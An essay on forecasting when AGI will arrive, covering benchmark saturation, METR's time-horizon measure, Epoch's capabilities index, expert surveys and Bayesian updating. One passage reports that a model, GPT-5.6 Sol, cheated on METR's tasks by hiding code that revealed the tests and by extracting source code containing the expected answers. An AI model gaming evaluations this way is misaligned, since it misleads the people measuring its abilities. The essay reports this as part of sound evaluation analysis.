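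A score near zero is a poor guide to how long it will stay there, partly because benchmark makers look for tasks that current models fail. ARC Prize, for example, says it wants tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. If a teacher makes an exam out of the questions a pupil got wrong last week, the pupil will start near zero because of how the questions were chosen, not because she knows nothing or learns slowly.

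Another reason is that progress on long tasks shows up late in the scores. Suppose a game takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of games. At 95% per step it will finish 36%, and at 99%, 82%. The model improves fairly steadily at each step, but its final score stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. This fits the earlier finding that models play version 3's games efficiently once they grasp the rules.

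The harness can also hide an ability the model already has. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a Pokémon game and helped settle an old mathematical conjecture, yet it scored 7.8% on puzzles that look like they were made for children. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test, but the jump to 38.3% on the public games supports its explanation.

Not every hard benchmark fills up within a year or two, but people remember the ones that did. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions from many subjects, is a counterexample. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Frank Downing, an analyst at the investment firm ARK Invest, who thought that models could saturate it if they improved as fast as they had on earlier academic tests. Scores have since improved a lot, but the exam isn't full. In September 2026, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

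Enthusiasts and sceptics both wrongly treat one gap between AI and people, chosen because somebody could measure it, as the whole distance to AGI. AGI therefore looks far away when that gap is wide and near when it closes.

### What a full benchmark is still good for

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but still warns that a full score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

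If that is right, a forecaster can still use a saturated benchmark to establish that AI had a certain ability by a certain date. By September 2026, for example, a general-purpose model could learn an unfamiliar game of this kind as efficiently as most people. Anyone whose forecast assumed AI couldn't do that has to revise it. In that sense, passing a test is more useful for ruling out late dates than for picking an early one.

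How far to revise a forecast depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of AGI within five years. She thought ARC-AGI-3 had a 60% chance of being saturated this quickly if AGI was that close, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. After Astra's result, she should raise her 20% to about 33%. But if she had noticed that benchmarks saturate quickly anyway, and put the two chances at 90% and 80%, she should only move to about 22%. As saturation becomes more routine, each new case should change forecasts less.

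We can also learn something from how quickly benchmarks saturate. Version 1 of ARC-AGI lasted for years, version 2 for about a year and a half, and version 3 for six months or so. This is probably partly because AI is improving faster, but laboratories may also be putting more effort into well-known tests as soon as they appear. Three versions aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

A benchmark's scores can't reliably predict when it will saturate, let alone when AGI will arrive. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% to 13% between July and October 2025. A straight line through those two scores reaches 97.6% in the middle of 2028, nearly two years after Astra reached that score. A line through the ARC-AGI-2 scores of May and December 2025 misses by only a few months, but nobody could have known in advance that it would be the more accurate of the two.

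Once a benchmark is full, its score stops rising even if models keep improving, so the organisers have to add harder tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a new robotics test that was still a research preview, and that the firm was already working on harder tasks for it. Adding harder tasks keeps a test useful for ranking the latest models, but scores from before and after the change should not be plotted on the same line.

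ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI systems on open-ended innovation and self-improvement. These abilities are closer to what many people mean by AGI than solving grid puzzles is, but they will be much harder to score.

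## Do measures built to track trends give firmer dates?

Two research groups have built measures of AI progress that, unlike a single benchmark, have no maximum score. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from results on many benchmarks. Both measures have risen steadily enough that forecasters are tempted to extrapolate the trends.

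### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) begins with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and modifying a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

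To find out how long the tasks take, the researchers timed skilled people doing most of them. These people had about five years' experience on average, and their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one very slow person doesn't distort it much. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

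AI models then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Longer tasks are generally harder for models, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. METR (2026) found a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and those results imply a β of about 0.6. The curve therefore gives Opus 4.6 just over an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 56% on an eight-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

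The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date. On a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, the points lie close to a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

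The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe how hard a task is, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which was then about two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

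### Counting doublings to a month or a year

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone, partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes about 3.8 doublings, and going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4.

The date depends on how long a doubling takes. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January and calculated a doubling time of 196 days from leading models released since 2019, 131 days from those since 2023, and 89 days from those since 2024. The table starts from the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026.

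| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (the trend since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months (close to the trend since 2023) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days (the trend since 2019) | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The earliest and latest dates in the table are three years apart, although all six start from the same measurement. The choice of fitting period moves the one-month date by 13 months and the one-year date by 26, so the forecast is less certain for more ambitious targets.

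The trend since 2019 has the longest record, but recent growth has been faster. In a January 2026 post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced about 2.4-fold growth. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for the one-month horizon was mid-2029. Even the row with the slowest growth in the table gives a date more than a year earlier, because by February 2026 horizons had risen well above the earlier trend.

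A doubling time of 89 days isn't a safe choice either. METR got 109 days for the same period with its old set of tasks. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by 20 days, which moves the one-year date by about five months. METR has since corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the dates. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was six hours instead of 12, every date would be one doubling time later, a delay of between three and six and a half months. METR's main defence of the measure is that if the tasks are too easy or too hard, the error affects all models in much the same way. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the line than in any single model's horizon. They argue that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, within a decade AI would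 still be able to do many software tasks that take days or weeks.

### How the AI Futures Project turns a horizon into a forecast

None of the dates so far is for AGI. Kwa and colleagues say their forecast is about month-long software tasks, not a system that can do a month of any kind of work. To use a horizon to date a more general milestone, someone has to decide how long the horizon must be.

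The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. This milestone is narrower than AGI on most definitions, but it matters to anyone who expects AI to speed up the building of its own successors. The forecasters openly choose the time horizon that such a system would need, then estimate when the trend will reach it.

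Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which contributed to his earlier forecast. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. Nobody has built an Automated Coder and measured its horizon, so neither figure can be checked against a test result, though one year may well be the better estimate.

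Forecasters must also decide whether the horizon will keep doubling at the same rate. A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. METR accepts this as a good argument that growth will eventually speed up. Growth could also slow down, for example if companies can't keep adding computing power at the same rate.

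The table below uses a much simpler model than the AI Futures Project's to show how much this matters. It starts from Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and the first doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | One-year horizon | Three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | Late 2027 | Early 2028 |
| The same time as the one before | Summer 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 10% more time than the one before | Summer 2029 | Summer 2030 |

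Cutting the requirement from three years to one saves about three months in the top row and 13 months in the bottom row. In the top row, the horizon also becomes infinite in June 2029, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 4 months + 3.6 months + 3.24 months and so on adds up to only 40 months. If every doubling took the same time, the horizon would never become infinite, so this date depends entirely on a small change in each doubling.

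In the AI Futures Project's model, a single parameter controls how the difficulty of doublings changes. METR reports that varying this parameter moves the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it. On its tracker, METR defends a steady exponential because it fits models from 2019 to early 2025 better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. That is a good reason to use the exponential as a default, but the curves in the table would have been hard to tell apart early on.

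### The tests are running out of long tasks

A time horizon has no maximum value, but measuring a long one requires long tasks, and no task in METR's set takes more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had human times for just five of those. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A forecast of month-long or year-long horizons is therefore about tasks several times longer than any METR has given to a model.

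Near the limit, a model's horizon can fall when its results improve. As an experiment, METR changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The curve used to estimate the horizon assumes that a strong model will almost never fail an easy task, so a few careless failures flatten it. A flatter curve stays higher on long tasks, and there are too few of them to pull it back down. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

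Other reasonable choices also lower the figure. With only the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. One correction for errors in task lengths gave 7 hours 38 minutes, and the two changes together gave 5 hours 20 minutes. All these figures are within METR's wide margin of error. At four months per doubling, even the lowest figure would delay the projected dates by only about five months.

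The task lengths are a weakness because the horizon is measured in them. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for a task the contributor built, METR's data listed the easy version as 18 hours and the hard version as 10.

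Small samples also make estimates less reliable at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. A company that trained a model on a few kinds of task in that range could have raised its horizon a lot. Opus 4.6's score dropped without the public tasks, but when METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the score.

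The clearest breakdown came in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In some tasks, it hid code in its submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it dug out source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | One-year horizon, at 4 months per doubling |
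|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | January 2029 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | February 2028 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | June 2027 or earlier |

The dates in the last column are simple extrapolations from the model's release in July 2026, and METR doesn't regard any of the three horizons as robust. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which seems the most sensible rule for forecasting useful work, since an employer wouldn't accept an answer obtained by cheating. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the rule may understate its ability.

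The result also can't show which trend is right. Starting from Opus 4.6, doubling times of 196 days, four months and 89 days predict horizons of about 21, 29 and 40 hours for July 2026. The interval of 5 to 40 hours includes all three.

METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is probably right, but METR used the trend to judge its measurement of Sol, so the measurement can't then confirm the trend. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

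### A task in a test and a task at work

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. For earlier models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, and that both grew at nearly the same rate. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon would reach one month in the summer of 2028 and one year in September 2029, in each case more than a year later than the 50% horizon.

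Those dates may be too late, because some of the alternative curves that METR tried give recent models an 80% horizon twice as long. But some work needs success rates of 98% or more, and METR can't measure a 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

Time horizons depend even more on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models processed screen images poorly. METR also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. If the gap between software and visual computer use hasn't narrowed,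 and both horizons double every four months, visual computer use will reach any given horizon about two years after software does.

Even within software, METR's task times make the models look more capable than they would against people who know the code, because METR timed people who were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make real repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did as well as their time horizons predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio holds elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take somebody who knows the project between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

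Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for testing models on contrived tasks and comparing them with a small, biased sample of its own peers. METR largely accepts the criticism about realism. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and can be marked by a program, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messiness on 16 factors, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. They reply that performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

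This is decent evidence that a tidy test can measure the speed of progress. But the messier tasks also came from METR's set, and a program could still score them, so the comparison may not hold for work that can't be scored automatically. To predict when AI will be able to do real jobs, a forecaster also needs to know how far its performance on those jobs lags behind its performance on the test tasks, which the slope doesn't show.

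Hours may not be the right measure of difficulty for every kind of work. OpenAI built a test from paid freelance software jobs and found that models were no less likely to succeed on the expensive ones, although price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. METR says it doesn't know why. It also questions what a three-year horizon would mean, because people on three-year projects get feedback and help from colleagues, and its tasks include neither.

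A planner can use the measure without extrapolating the trend. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing concrete triggers in advance, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. If that happens, anyone planning for a late arrival of AGI should reconsider, whatever date the trend had given.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The ECI needs no human times, so it avoids the problem of how long a task takes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adapts a technique from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. Suppose one student takes an easy exam and a medium one, and another takes the medium exam and a hard one. Their results on the medium exam show how the two students compare, and this in turn helps show how much harder the hard exam is than the easy one. Epoch does the same with AI models and benchmarks,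 using this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

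A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Epoch now does this with a Bayesian method, which gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks, so scores on the index don't reach a ceiling as they do on a single test. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. Its earlier analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. Extending the newer trend gives a best score of 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% chance that a record-setting model released then would score between 166 and 176.

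This is a forecast of a score, and no score on the scale is defined as AGI. Epoch says that a single ECI value is meaningless by itself and that only differences between models are meaningful. One way to interpret those differences is to convert them into METR's time horizons. When Epoch launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. By that conversion, a one-month horizon would be 19 points above Opus 4.6 and a one-year horizon 37 points above it. If scores rise by 14 points a year, models would reach these horizons in about June 2027 and September 2028. Both dates are within two months of those obtained by assuming that the horizon doubles every four months.

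The agreement adds little, because Epoch got its conversion rate of 5 points per doubling by comparing its index with METR's horizons. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months. The conversion also shows that a straight line on Epoch's graph and an exponential curve on METR's can describe the same progress.

Companies may publish only their best benchmark results, so Epoch also runs its own tests for the index and collects scores from independent leaderboards, including those results whether they are good or bad. It has no full solution for companies that train for the benchmarks, and says it probably overestimates some models as a result. The index also has any gaps found in the benchmarks it combines, such as missing tests of long-term memory. Epoch did the underlying research with researchers and funding from Google DeepMind, and calls it "just an early attempt" at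 joining benchmarks together.

Forecasts that extend a steady trend in the index can be wrong by years. Models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. At that rate, the score for June 2026 would have been about 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, a level the old trend wouldn't have reached until 2029. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect such accelerations, including any that come from AI systems doing AI research. But the index can detect an acceleration only after the models that show it have come out, when forecasts based on the old trend are already wrong.

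## How much do experts' dates depend on the definition?

In October 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later, even though the two events sound almost identical.

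### Every task or every job

The wording comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The tasks question, which 1,714 people answered, was about "high-level machine intelligence" and specified that the machines must be unaided. The occupations question, which 774 people answered, was about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. In both cases, Grace and colleagues told participants to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

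An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, including a surgeon's. Anyone who gives machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 should therefore give them about the same chance, or a higher one, of doing every occupation by then. The researchers' combined answers were inconsistent with this, giving machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 but the same chance of doing every occupation only by 2037.

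Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the occupations question, participants had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just named such a job may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. But the survey didn't vary these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much either matters.

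Participants were told to ignore adoption, so Sarma and colleagues are wrong to describe the occupations date, in their RAND review, as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. RAND says language models drafted most of the review. The error is small, but it makes a puzzling result look sensible.

The gap predates 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey in the series, in which 352 researchers put full automation of labour about 120 years away, far later than they expected machines to be able to do every task.

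| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the dates and some details of the sample. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got a response rate of about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for participants. The answers also predate ARC-AGI-2 and were given eight months before GPT-5 came out, so 2042 is a poor guide to what the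 same people would say now.

Researchers' date for AI doing every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That year, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. If researchers had worked out the date for "every task" from their dates for particular tasks, it probably would not have moved so much further. They may instead have been reporting a general impression of AI progress.

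### The same event, asked about in two ways

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question while keeping the definition fixed. They asked half the participants for the chance that machines could do every task within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They asked the other half for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. A consistent forecaster would give the same probability curve either way. In 2023, the 50% point was 34 years away in the answers about fixed years and 17 years away in the answers about fixed probabilities.

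That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 that made news. The shift still seems real, because even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. But anyone comparing dates from different surveys should first check that the surveys used the same form of question.

Researchers' answers about their own fields led to another estimate. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their field had covered since they started working in it, then assumed that it would cover the rest at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that researchers gave for every task when asked directly, and far below the 93 years for every occupation.

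Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average crossed 50%. That year isn't the typical researcher's answer, and when researchers disagree, a few of them can move it by decades. Suppose 49 out of 100 researchers are sure that AGI will arrive by 2040, and 51 are sure it will come after 2100. The average stays at 49% from 2040 to 2100, so the published date is some time after 2100. If two of the 51 switch to the earlier view, the date becomes 2040.

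Real answers are more spread out than this, but the occupations date still seems fragile for the same reason. The average chance experts give for every occupation takes 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, while the chance for every task rises about two points a year. If every expert became five points more confident, the occupations date would move by about ten years and the tasks date by two or three.

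### Other definitions and other dates

"Every task" is a very demanding standard. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, emphasises that it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones, and that machines must be both better and cheaper. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a less demanding definition of human-level machine intelligence, under which machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That definition leaves out roughly the hardest tenth of the work and doesn't require machines to be cheaper.

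The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Excluding physical jobs such as plumbing makes this definition easier to meet, but requiring the system to beat very good lawyers, not just average ones, makes it harder. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the institute's April and May 2026 survey of its panel. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests.

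Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. A forecaster who accepted both that figure and the 2050 median would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%), and wouldn't reach 50% until later. Quoting "2050" without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it is. The condition also depends on the panel agreeing that AGI exists, and the dispute over Chen and colleagues' essay suggests that agreement could take time.

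The institute's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 come from surveys that differ in who answered, when they answered and how the question worked, as well as in the definition, so the eight-year gap doesn't measure how much harder the institute's definition is. The institute's experts gave the later date even though they answered more than a year later, after large gains on many benchmarks, and didn't have to allow for manual work. The definition alone could explain this only if beating the 90th percentile is far harder than beating ordinary workers.

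Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, avoids phrases like "every task" and lists tests instead. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can do four things:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, an old contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, having seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training
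- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

A harder question concerns the "first general AI system". The system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who can use text, images and sound to try to expose it as an AI. It must also control a robot that assembles a model car from instructions, average 90% on a large set of exam questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

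Sarma and colleagues report that, over the long run, both forecasts went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. The recent movement has been toward later dates. In August 2025, the median for weakly general AI was April 2027, but by July 2026 it was August 2028, so the expected wait had grown from 20 months to 25. Benchmark scores rose steeply over the same period, which doesn't contradict the later date, since a record score on ARC-AGI or FrontierMath doesn't satisfy any of the four conditions. Metaculus's list of questions gives the dates without reasons, so it would be a guess to say that forecasters had lost confidence in AI.

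Metaculus's approach lets people eventually settle who was right, but many people wouldn't call a system that met its criteria AGI. A system could explore every room in the game and still be unable to hold down a job. A system that did most office work might also fail the criteria on a technicality about its training data.

Forecasts also depend on whether the definition requires AI to be in use. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It separately gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of all knowledge work less than ten years after AGI arrives. Together, the two forecasts put that level of use in the mid-2040s or a little later. Both come from the same forecaster, with the same evidence and view of the technology,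 so the difference of about a decade is due to the choice of event.

| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including one with a robot | October 2032 |
| *My AI Opinions* | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
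| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

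Under a loose enough definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The sample is small, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

 

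In the same poll, 52% of the researchers think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since about 66% think that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, at least 19 of the 103 must hold both views. They either expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

### What is left when the definition is fixed

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement about AGI. They observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

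In the AI Impacts surveys, participants gave a wide range of dates even when they answered the same question about when machines could do every task. The margin of error around the combined forecast shrank between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to growing agreement. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Both groups read the same definition, so it can't explain this difference.

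Experts' forecasts may also depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). University researchers were more sceptical than researchers at the leading AI companies about AI explosively speeding up its own development. Company researchers see unreleased models, which could make them better informed, but they also work among people who are betting on rapid progress. With only 25 interviews, we can't tell which of these matters more.

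Sarma and colleagues give more weight to the shift towards earlier dates because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they treat as independent methods. The methods are probably less independent than they suggest, since survey participants, traders and modellers all watched the same products come out, and many of them read one another's forecasts. The review makes a stronger point when it says that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's record.

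### How well do experts predict the scores?

Benchmark forecasts can be compared with actual scores, so they offer a partial check on experts' predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the level expected for 2030 about five years early.

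The problems change over time, and later sets may be harder, but the Forecasting Research Institute counts 33% as the minimum when it judges the forecasts. It concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and says it found the same in earlier research.

Experts have also predicted dates that were too early. Newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, apparently because researchers had come to think their first forecasts were too optimistic. Moving all of experts' dates earlier would therefore be too simple a correction.

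Even if experts' benchmark forecasts were consistently biased, we wouldn't know how to correct their dates for AGI. An expert who expected 14% and saw 33% was wrong about programming problems, but she may also have overestimated or underestimated how much programming skill contributes to AGI. If AI can become excellent at programming contests while remaining poor at most jobs, her AGI date might not need to change.

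### How far should a surprising score move a forecast?

As with Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the answer depends on how much likelier the score was if AGI is coming soon than if it isn't. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the score if AGI comes by 2030 ÷ chance of the score if it doesn't)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, or odds of 2 to 3, and a model then gets a surprisingly high score. If that score was twice as likely in a world where AGI comes by 2030 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 4 to 3, or 57%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, they become 2.4 to 3, or 44%. Two people who start with the same forecast and accept the same score as genuine can therefore end up 13 points apart.

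She can't tell from the ratio alone what to do if the high score doesn't appear. She needs both chances for that, and the table gives one example for each ratio.

| Chance of the score if AGI comes by 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio | Forecast if the score appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 57% | 28% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 44% | 21% |

In the bottom row, missing the expected score would lower the forecast by almost half, a much bigger change than reaching that score would cause. Forecasters who raise their estimates after every record should be just as ready to lower them when an expected record doesn't come.

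Nobody can measure the ratio directly, because that would require a record of many worlds, some where AGI followed within a few years and some where it didn't. We have only one world, and its outcome is still unknown. Benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum don't help much, because we won't know until 2030 whether they belong with the cases where AGI followed.

The definition of AGI puts some limits on how much a benchmark score should change a forecast. A high programming score should matter more to a forecaster who defines AGI as a system that automates AI research than to one who requires machines that can also wire a house. The AI Futures Project ties its Automated Coder to a particular time horizon, so a longer measured horizon bears fairly directly on that forecast. For AI Impacts' "every occupation" definition, the same result might be very weak evidence.

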